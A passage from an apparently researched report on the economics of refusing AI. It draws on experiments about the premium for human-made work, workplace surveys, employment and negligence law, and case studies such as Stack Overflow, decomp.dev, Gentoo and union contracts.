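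All of this evidence covers freelancers whether or not they use AI. Those who use it may be able to make up for lower demand by finishing more jobs, but the price of each job may then fall, as the freelancers in *Using the Tool That Replaces You* reported. If a $100 job takes ten hours without AI and four hours with it, and clients cut the price to $50, a freelancer who adopts AI goes from earning $10 an hour to $12.50, while one who refuses it drops to $5.

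### Ratings and payments for identical work

A refuser could escape these lower prices if clients paid extra for human work. To test whether they would, researchers show participants the same work but tell some that a person made it and others that AI did, so any difference in their answers comes from the label.

People consistently rate writing higher when it is labelled as human. In *Everyone Prefers Human Writers, Including AI*, Haverals and Martin (2025) used passages from Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style*, which tells one trivial story in 99 ways, and imitations by GPT-4. The 556 human participants favoured text labelled as human by 13.7 percentage points. *The Artificial Intelligence Disclosure Penalty* combined 16 experiments involving 27,491 participants. An AI label lowered ratings of creative writing by 6.2% on average, according to Particle.news' *Studies Find AI Matches Average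 Creativity but Trails Top Humans*. PsyPost reports that the researchers tried poems and stories, different emotional tones, and human, alien or robot characters, but none of these changes reliably reduced the penalty.

The penalty also applied when readers believed that a person had written the text with AI's help. This is encouraging for groups that refuse AI, because most of their competitors will be people who use it. Competitors who are honest about using AI would receive the lower rating.

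*Struggle Premium* (2026) reports a survey in which 72.9% of respondents said they would pay more for human-made creative work. But saying so did not require them to spend any money, and anyone who feels that artists deserve support has good reason to say yes.

Abel and Johnson (2025), in *AI Bias for Creative Writing*, measured how much money and time 654 Americans would give up to finish a short story. All of them read the first part of the same story, which GPT-4 had written in the style of the novelist Jason Brown. Half believed that Brown had written it, and the other half knew that it came from ChatGPT. After that part, the experimenters asked how much of a 50-cent bonus they would give up to read the ending, and how many minutes they would spend copying out text for it. A random draw set the price, and participants who had offered at least that much paid it and read on, so it was in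 their interest to give their true limit.

Readers who thought the story came from AI rated it clearly lower, by 0.28 standard deviations. A standard deviation measures how widely people's answers vary, and differences of 0.2 to 0.3 usually count as small. Yet these readers offered almost the same amount of money and were willing to work for almost the same amount of time. The average offer was about 18 cents, and the human label added 0.2 cents, or 1.1%, which could easily be chance.

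Afterwards, 36.6% of participants said they would pay more for a story by a person. Most of them said this was because human writing means more to them, and nearly two-thirds cited concern for writers' livelihoods. But even in this group, participants who saw the AI label offered about as much as those who saw Brown's name. Those who refuse AI can therefore infer very little about sales from stated support for human writers.

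The experiment may miss some kinds of premium. Readers in the middle of a story want to know how it ends, whoever wrote it, so the label might matter more when they choose what to start reading. The participants also paid in private, whereas someone who hangs a painting in the living room or gives a book as a present may pay extra partly because other people will know that a person made it.

### When AI's work is better

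Label experiments hold quality constant, but customers of a producer that refuses AI compare different works. In *Creative destruction*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) ran a market in which quality could differ. Across three studies with 1,025 participants, some people designed simple computer games, starting from basic versions of games like Tetris, and others paid to play them. An AI system also designed games by itself, with one attempt at each game and no way to test the result.

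Players offered an average of 47 cents for the AI's games and 37 cents for those designed by people who were both players and designers. The AI's games also beat those of 180 professionals, including game developers and graphic designers, though by a smaller margin. Players found the AI's games more fun, more polished and more creative.

Telling players who had designed a game made no clear difference to how much they offered for it. They offered 6.8 cents more for the AI's games than for human-designed ones without labels, and 6.0 cents more with labels. The human label was therefore worth at most about 0.8 cents, and that difference could be due to chance. Telling some players that their money would go to the human designer did not make them pay more either. Players had noticed the labels, since they later remembered them correctly for nearly 93% of games.

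However, none of the designers refused AI. They all instructed an AI system that wrote the code, so players were choosing between AI guided by a person and AI alone. Players might place a higher value on a game programmed by hand. The games were also anonymous and lasted about a minute, whereas readers often follow an author for years.

The designers badly overestimated how well their games would compete with the AI's. Before reading the AI's ideas, the amateurs expected its games to sell for 9 cents less than their own, and the professionals expected 17 cents less. They changed their minds as soon as they read them. Some professionals may be refusing AI because they believe their taste will protect them from competition, and they could learn too late that customers don't prefer their work.

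Better AI work makes it harder for a refuser to survive in a niche. The premium for human-made work then has to cover both the cost gap and the value buyers place on the AI version's higher quality. If a human translation costs 20 dollars more to produce, and a client thinks the AI version's higher quality is worth 10 dollars, the client must value the human translator's involvement at 30 dollars or more.

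### Labels that nobody can check

Buyers can pay extra for human work only if they can identify it. In the games experiment, players who saw no labels put the chance that a person had designed a game at 59% for the AI's games and 58% for the human ones. *Beauty Is Human* (2026) points out that label experiments do not show what people believe when nobody tells them who made a work. It also found that people who love an AI-generated picture think a human made it, so some of the admiration that refusers hope to earn for being human goes to competitors who use AI.

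False labels reduce the premium even among buyers who value human work. Suppose a client would pay 20 dollars extra for a human translation but believes that half the translations sold as human come from a machine. The label is worth only 10 dollars to that client. A translator who needs the full 20 to cover her costs goes out of business. A cheat who secretly uses a machine spends 20 dollars less and can still charge the extra 10, which earns him 10 dollars more per job than a translator who admits to using one. As honest translators leave, a larger share of the labels are false and clients trust them even less. The economist George Akerlof described this process in 1970, with used cars as his example.

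Etsy, which sells crafts and art, requires sellers to disclose AI use, but sellers told WIRED that it does not strictly enforce the rule. The stock-image marketplace checks submissions and has tools for detecting AI, so its labels are more trustworthy than Etsy's. But it still sold large numbers of labelled AI images, so an honest label does not create a premium for human work where buyers don't care whether AI was used.

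In 2025 the Authors Guild, which represents American writers, introduced a "Human Authored" mark that authors can put on their books. The mark depends mainly on the author's word. Nobody appears to have published figures on whether it increases sales, and Abel and Johnson noted in January 2025 that no one had yet studied how AI labels affect book sales. A bookseller could test the mark fairly simply by showing it to some website visitors, hiding it from others, and comparing how many in each group bought the book.

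In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) expect proof of origin to become more valuable as AI makes the work itself cheap. A translator might record her screen while she works, or an illustrator might file dated sketches with an independent body. Such records would protect people who refuse AI from competitors who falsely claim to, but would also add to the refusers' costs. If working without AI costs 20 dollars more per job and proof costs another 5, clients have to pay 25 dollars extra to cover both.

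### How much of a market could the premium sustain?

We can roughly estimate how many clients a refuser could keep by comparing the measured premium for human work with the saving from AI. Suppose 1,000 clients each used to pay a freelancer 100 dollars for a job that they can now get done with AI for 30 dollars, the more cautious of Stevens's two figures. A client will stay with the freelancer only if human work is worth at least 70 dollars extra to them.

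The readers in Abel and Johnson's experiment offered 1.1% more for the human label. If these clients feel the same, the premium averages 1.10 dollars per job, or 1,100 dollars for all 1,000 of them. The clients surely differ, and the best case for freelancers is that a few care a great deal and the rest don't care at all. But 1,100 dollars is only enough for 15 clients to have a premium of 70 dollars each. In general, if no client prefers AI for its own sake,

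largest possible share of clients = average premium / cost gap,

which here is 1.10/70, or about 1.6%. Freelancers who refuse AI would lose more than 98% of their income from these clients.

This ceiling depends heavily on uncertain numbers. Abel and Johnson's margin of error allows a premium of up to roughly 14%, which would raise the ceiling to 20%. If employees spend 40 dollars' worth of time on each AI job, the cost gap shrinks to 30 dollars, and the ceiling is 3.7% with the lower premium and 47% with the higher one. The calculation also assumes that businesses buying services share the tastes of people reading a short story for a few cents. Some buyers will pay far more for the old method, as they do for Swiss watches, but they would not show up in an experiment with a 50-cent bonus.

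The cost gap matters at least as much as the premium. If the gap were only $1.40 on a $100 job, as the executives' average forecast implied, the same small premium could sustain up to 79% of the market.

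## Surveys and case reports: professions, workplaces and online communities that have refused

People who refuse AI face pressure from more than customers. An employer can dismiss them even if their customers are happy, and a court may one day treat their refusal as negligence. Reports from 2025 and 2026 describe several of these pressures and some groups that have tried to resist them together.

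### How many workers abstain, and why

In the second quarter of 2026, 52% of American workers used AI in their jobs, according to a Gallup poll reported in Semafor's *More US employees are using AI, poll finds* (2026). Nearly half did not, but some of them had little opportunity to refuse it, since only 47% of all workers said their organisation had adopted AI tools.

An earlier Gallup survey of 23,717 employees, conducted in February 2026, comes closer to identifying people who refuse AI. Kemp's *AI in the Workplace* reports the reasons given by employees who rarely or never used the AI their employers offered. Respondents could give more than one reason.

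| Reason | Never use AI | Use it infrequently |
|---|---|---|
| Prefer to keep working as they do now | 46% | 36% |
| Worry about privacy, security or compliance | 43% | 38% |
| Ethically opposed to AI | 43% | 25% |
| Do not believe AI can help with their work | 39% | 22% |

If 20 of 100 people in such a workplace never used AI, eight or nine of them would object to it on ethical grounds. Some of those would also think it useless for their work, so they may have lost nothing by avoiding it. The second column is more informative, because a quarter of infrequent users are ethically opposed to AI and use it anyway. Some may think a little use is acceptable, and others may have given in to a manager, as some visual artists have.

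Managers seem to influence how often employees use AI. Among employees who strongly agreed that their manager supported AI use, 78% used it at least a few times a week, compared with 44% of the rest. Sanders (2026) reports that more workers also fear that new technology will replace their jobs, so some of those who use AI probably do so out of worry.

### Employers who require AI

Some employers do more than encourage AI use. Slashdot's *Is Mandating AI Use in the Workplace Backfiring?* (2026) quotes a Washington Post report that some companies require staff to spend a set amount of time on AI platforms or use a set number of tokens, the small units of text by which AI companies measure use. An objector could meet such a quota with pointless requests and otherwise work as before. *Why one company won't reward workers for the time AI saves them* (Stoller, 2026) reports that Mimecast, a cybersecurity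 company, grades employees on AI in their performance reviews but gives no credit for time saved.

A few employers have dismissed people for not adopting AI. Brian Armstrong, who runs the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, said in August 2025 that he had given his engineers a week to start using AI coding tools and had fired some who had no good reason for missing the deadline. He did not say whether they objected to AI or just hadn't got round to using it. In Peck (2026), *AI's anti-change agents*, a recruiter says some companies are replacing 20% to 30% of their executives because they "can't make the jump into AI".

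Gallup's February survey suggests that people who rarely or never use AI lose their jobs more often. James and Pendell, in *U.S. Workers Continue to Report Downsizing*, found that 62% of laid-off workers used AI once a year or less, compared with 50% of people in work. The odds of having been laid off were about 1.6 times as high for this group as for more frequent users. Among technology workers, the estimated probability of having been laid off was 18% for those who used AI less than monthly and 6% for the others, according to Bloomberg Law's *Tech Workers Who Rarely Use AI Face Triple the Layoff Risk* (2026).

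The figure for technology workers is less reliable than it looks because it is based on only about 86 people, 13% of the 660 laid-off workers surveyed. Gallup adjusted for age, education and industry, but not for how good people were at their jobs or exactly what they did. Jones (2026), in *AI Benefits at Work Unevenly Distributed*, notes that AI users are more likely to have good jobs already, and people in good jobs may be less likely to be laid off whether or not they use AI. Only 1% of those laid off named AI or automation as the main cause. Some employers may not have told workers that AI was the cause, but the survey gives little evidence that many people have lost their jobs for refusing AI.

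Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 gives some protection to American workers who object to AI as a matter of belief. It requires employers to make reasonable allowances for sincere religious beliefs, and it can cover non-religious convictions too. According to *As bosses push workers to use AI* (Osmonbekov, 2026), David Durman, a research administrator at the University of Kentucky, became the first Humanist to obtain an exemption from using AI under this law. He argued that his beliefs require him to take personal responsibility for the morality of his actions. Erin Maus, a software engineer in North Carolina and a Unitarian Universalist, won a similar exemption on environmental and ethical grounds.

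The employer agreed in both cases, so neither set a legal precedent, as Nugent (2026) points out in *The right to not use AI at work*. An employer that objected could argue that the exemption causes undue hardship, which the US Supreme Court defined in 2023 as a substantial burden on the business as a whole. A large university can easily accommodate one administrator who works a little more slowly, but he would have a much harder case to win if AI let each of his colleagues do the work of five people. The protection is therefore likely to weaken as AI improves, and it has never covered an engineer who objects only because he thinks AI writes bad code.

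### Clients, courts and the duty of competence

Self-employed professionals have no employer to make them use AI, but clients who know what it can save may press them to lower their fees. In February 2026 the Financial Times reported that the accounting firm KPMG had pressed its own auditor, Grant Thornton UK, to charge less, arguing that AI would make the audit cheaper. The fee fell by about 14%, from $416,000 to $357,000. For a firm without AI that has costs of $80 for every $100 it charges, the same cut would reduce profit from $20 to $6, a 70% drop.

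In law, the pressure comes partly from hourly billing. The American Bar Association, the main US lawyers' body, advised in 2024 that lawyers who bill by the hour may charge only for the time they spend. If AI cuts the drafting of a contract from ten hours to four, a lawyer who uses it and charges $400 an hour has to bill $1,600 instead of $4,000, though they can take on more clients in the hours saved. A lawyer who refuses AI can legitimately bill all ten hours, but has to explain to the client why the same contract costs $2,400 more.

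Lawyers who refuse AI may have to justify that choice to a judge. In 2018 an Ontario judge reduced the legal costs that the losing side had to pay the winner, and remarked that AI research tools would have saved the winner's lawyers much of their preparation time. He also had other reasons for the reduction, so the case is only an early hint of how courts might treat such refusals.

Professional rules could eventually make refusal itself a breach of duty. Lawyers have to be competent, and the Bar Association's advice allows that they may one day need AI to do certain tasks competently. The negligence argument usually starts from a much older American case about two tugboats, which lost their barges in a storm in 1928. Neither had a working radio that could have picked up the weather warnings. Few tugs carried one, but the appeal judge, Learned Hand, ruled in 1932 that a whole industry may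 be too slow to adopt a new device. He later put the principle as a formula. Leaving out a precaution is negligent if

*B* < *P* × *L*,

where *B* is the cost of the precaution, *P* is the probability of the harm it would prevent and *L* is the size of that harm.

Breast screening shows how Hand's test might apply to AI. In a Swedish trial with more than 100,000 women, doctors found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without it. Suppose the AI costs $5 per woman and each missed cancer does $100,000 of harm. For 1,000 women, the AI costs $5,000 and prevents about $140,000 of harm. Even if half of the extra cancers would never have made anyone ill, the AI would prevent about $70,000 of harm, so a clinic that refused it would fail the test.

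Doctors who refuse AI are legally safer than this calculation implies, at least for now. American courts usually judge doctors by what other competent doctors do, so a radiologist who refuses AI has a good defence while most colleagues also refuse it, but that defence weakens as they adopt AI. Lawyers currently run more risk from using AI badly than from refusing it, since courts have fined many of them for citing cases that a chatbot invented. A lawyer who refuses AI avoids that risk but still has to check the other side's citations.

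### Recruits who expect a field to decline

A profession can lose recruits merely because people predict its decline. In 2016 the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton said medical schools should stop training radiologists, because AI would soon read scans better than they could. In a Canadian survey published in 2019, about a sixth of the medical students who would otherwise have made radiology their first choice said they would not consider it because of AI.

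The expected decline in radiology did not happen. In 2025 American hospitals offered a record 1,208 training places in the field, and employers were struggling to fill vacancies. But radiologists had adopted AI, so their example doesn't show what would happen to a profession that refused it.

A fall in recruitment also shrinks a profession slowly. If 250 people join each year and stay for 40 years, the profession has 10,000 members. If a sixth of those recruits stay away each year, membership falls to about 8,300, but only after 40 years. The forecast would have to keep deterring students all that time, and students tend to notice when a field has more jobs than applicants.

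### Stack Overflow banned AI answers and lost its questions

Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer one another's questions, banned answers written by ChatGPT on 5 December 2022, five days after the chatbot appeared. Its moderators said that the answers looked right but were too often wrong, and that volunteers could not check them all. New questions then fell from more than 100,000 a month to about 25,000 by December 2024, though the ban may not have caused the decline.

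Stack Overflow's ban on ChatGPT answers probably contributed little to the site's decline. *Large language models reduce public knowledge sharing on online Q&A platforms* (Del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs, 2024) compared Stack Overflow with similar Russian and Chinese sites, whose users had limited access to ChatGPT, and with mathematics forums, where ChatGPT was then of little help. Within six months of ChatGPT's release, activity on Stack Overflow had fallen by about 25% relative to these sites. It fell most for the most widely used programming languages, which ChatGPT handled best, although the ban covered all languages equally. People also stopped asking questions, although the ban did not prevent them from asking. Anyone who wanted ChatGPT's answer could get it directly from ChatGPT in seconds, so lifting the ban would have done little to bring them back.

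The decline also had causes other than ChatGPT. Activity had been falling before 2022, and many newcomers found the site unfriendly. Burtch, Lee and Chen (2024) found no similar fall in programmers' communities on Reddit, perhaps because people go there for company as well as answers.

The company that owns Stack Overflow never refused AI, and in 2023 it told moderators to stop removing most posts that they only suspected of being AI-written. Many moderators went on strike. The company laid off 28% of its staff that October, and in May 2024 it agreed to supply the site's content to OpenAI. Some users tried to delete their answers in protest, and the company suspended them. The company gained a new source of income from answers that volunteers had written without pay, while the volunteer community lost members and influence.

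### Had decomp.dev refused AI?

In October 2026 a smaller programmers' site, decomp.dev, announced that it was closing. It tracked projects to decompile video games by recreating their source code from the finished product. Fans do this to study old games, modify them or run them on new machines. Decompiling a moderately large game used to take several people years. According to *Video Game Reverse Engineering Community Shuts Down* (Koebler, 2026), recent AI models such as GPT-6 Astra have made the work trivially easy.

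The decompilation site decomp.dev had not refused AI. Its founder, who goes by Encounter, wrote that AI could speed up decompilation considerably with the right guidance and review. Each project made its own rules, according to VGC's *One of the biggest game decompilation sites is closing* (2026). Some kept AI out for legal or ethical reasons, some used it, and some allowed it but did not want careless contributions from strangers. Kicevski's *decomp.dev Disables Its Public Index as AI-Assisted Ports Strain the Community* (2026) reports that the closure was partial. Encounter took down the public list of projects and stopped accepting new ones, but existing projects kept their own pages.

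The projects that did refuse AI had no way to protect themselves, because anyone could copy their open code, use AI to complete a half-finished decompilation and release the result first. Encounter called these copies "hostile forks". The volunteers were unpaid, so they lost no income, but they lost the pleasure of watching a shared project slowly approach completion, which was their reason to take part. A video game only needs decompiling once, so the project is over when AI finishes it, whereas a chess club can survive machines that play better than its members because they can always play another game.

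### A no-AI rule that has held

Gentoo, a volunteer-maintained version of Linux, has so far kept its ban on contributions made with generative AI. Its council voted unanimously for the ban in April 2024 because of concerns about copyright, quality and ethics. Gentoo's review of 2025, published in January 2026, reported more than 100,000 changes to its main software collection, somewhat fewer than the year before. The project was planning to move the public copies of its code away from GitHub, partly because GitHub kept pushing its AI assistant on the project's pages.

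Gentoo can keep the rule because of conditions that most firms can't copy. It gives its software away, so no rival can undercut it, and it has few wages to pay. Its users chose an unusually laborious system in which they build most programs from source code, and many presumably care how the system is made. The rule is hard to enforce because reviewers often can't tell whether AI wrote a piece of code. It also covers only Gentoo's own work, and Gentoo still distributes programs by other people, who may use AI freely.

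### Pressure against using AI

Adopters also face pressure. *Companies rethinking approach of pushing staff to just use AI more* (The Irish Times, 2026) reports that by July 2026 some employers were reconsidering whether to urge staff to use AI more, because the costs had become a burden. At a dinner the writer attended, one executive described inheriting a $10 million AI bill that nobody could justify. The article also quotes Torsten Slok, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, who says companies outside the technology sector are pulling back because they have seen no financial return. Some banks have delayed larger changes because they fear being liable if an AI agent makes an unwanted purchase with a customer's money.

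The carmaker Ford installed 900 AI-assisted inspection cameras and automated quality systems in place of veteran engineers, but quality disappointed and the company found that it had relied on AI too soon. It then rehired veterans to train the systems and teach younger staff, and has since returned to the top of an industry quality ranking. Ryan McManus, who advises company boards on AI, tells the story in *The secret truth is corporate America is moving too slow on AI* (Lichtenberg, 2026). He mainly argues that cautious companies have competitors who won't wait, though he has a commercial interest in that advice. Ford did not give up AI, but its case suggests that companies that adopt AI may later pay for skills that refusers have kept.

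Colleagues and customers can also punish people for using AI. In four experiments with more than 4,400 participants, Reif, Larrick and Soll (2025) found that people judged workers who used AI to be lazier and less competent than those who used other kinds of help. The penalty shrank when the person judging also used AI, so it may fade as more people use it. In December 2025 the Indie Game Awards took back two prizes, including Game of the Year, from *Clair Obscur: Expedition 33* because its makers had used some AI-generated art during development, though the game had already sold millions of copies.

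The language-learning company Duolingo had a similar experience after its chief executive, Luis von Ahn, announced in April 2025 that it would become "AI-first". Angry users threatened to leave, and von Ahn later said that the reaction had slowed growth somewhat. But Duolingo had about 40% more daily users that summer than a year before. A competitor that refused AI would have found fewer disgruntled customers to win over than the online anger suggested.

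### Refusing together

Collective refusal can work where individual refusal fails, because much of the cost of refusing comes from competitors who use AI. Suppose two animation studios serve the same clients, and each studio's profit depends on whether it and the other studio use AI, as follows.

| | If its rival refuses AI | If its rival adopts AI |
|---|---|---|
| Studio refuses AI | 100 | 70 |
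| Studio adopts AI | 120 | 90 |

Each studio earns more by adopting AI, whatever its rival does. But if both adopt, each earns 90, whereas each would earn 100 if both refused. A promise to refuse is not enough, because either studio could gain 20 by breaking it while the other kept it. A fine of 30 for using AI solves the problem, because adopting would then earn a studio only 90 if its rival refused and 60 if its rival adopted, which is less than refusing would earn in either case.

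The fine only works on studios that have to pay it. If a foreign studio adopts AI and takes some clients from the two studios that obey the rule, those two might earn 70 each. Without the rule, which used to protect them from each other, they could have adopted AI too and earned 90 each. Clients also miss out on lower prices.

**Film and television.** The Writers Guild of America, which represents screenwriters, won limits on AI after a 148-day strike in 2023. Under that contract, a company could not require a writer to use AI or treat a machine's draft as source material. The second rule removed an obvious way to save money. Suppose a studio pays $100,000 for an original script and $40,000 for a rewrite. Without the rule, it could have AI produce a bad first draft and pay a writer $40,000 to repair it. The rule entitled the writer to the full $100,000, so the studio would gain very little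 by starting with an AI draft.

Writers could still use AI themselves if the company agreed, which may have helped hold the union together. In Park and Tegmark's model, some members of a movement have no reason to join a larger coalition because they would be worse off if the movement won. Writers who like working with AI would have been in that position if the union had demanded a complete ban.

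The actors' union, SAG-AFTRA, has mostly sought control over AI and payment for its use. Its contracts require producers to get an actor's consent before making a digital replica, and to pay for it. Video game performers struck for almost 11 months before they won similar terms in 2025. That September a production company introduced Tilly Norwood, an AI-generated "actress", and the union protested that such characters are built from performers' work without permission or pay. Producers who have signed the union's contracts must notify it before they use a synthetic performer and bargain over the use, but the contracts don't bind other producers.

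**American ports.** The International Longshoremen's Association, the dockworkers' union on the US East and Gulf coasts, went on strike for three days in October 2024. The contract its members approved in February 2025 runs until 2030, raises wages by 62% over six years and forbids equipment that works without human involvement. It allows employers to introduce partly automated machines if they protect jobs.

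London's dockers had banned work at new berths in one port, and ships went elsewhere. The American contract covers ports from Maine to Texas, so a shipping line cannot avoid it by moving from New York to Savannah. It can still send goods from Asia through Los Angeles, where another union has accepted automated terminals, and take them east by rail. That route is realistic for a container bound for Chicago but a poor choice for one going from Rotterdam to New Jersey. The dockworkers' protection therefore depends largely on geography, which does not protect screenwriters or translators.

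Freelancers also face a legal obstacle. American law lets employees bargain together, but it generally treats freelancers as separate businesses, which can break competition law by agreeing on the terms they will offer. If a few thousand illustrators jointly refused to work for clients that use AI, they might be taken to court, so they may need a legislature to impose the rule for them.

**Public law.** Some legislatures have begun to restrict the use of AI. Since August 2025, Illinois has forbidden anyone to offer therapy through AI, with fines of up to $10,000 per violation. Licensed therapists may use AI for administrative work, but they may not let it make treatment decisions or talk to clients. Illinois clinics therefore cannot legally replace their therapists with software and take clients from therapists who refuse to use AI.

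A new California law requires employers to support a dismissal with other evidence if technology is the main factor in the decision, according to International Business Times' *California Employers Will no Longer be Able to Fire People* (2026). The law reduces the cost disadvantage for employers that already have managers review every dismissal while Californian rivals left the decision to software. It does not help a worker whose manager dismisses her for refusing to use AI.

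Like a union contract, a state law leaves outsiders free to compete. A company in Nevada doesn't have to follow California's rule on dismissals. Illinois bars businesses from selling AI therapy, but people there can still discuss their problems with a general-purpose chatbot at any hour, for much less than a therapist charges.
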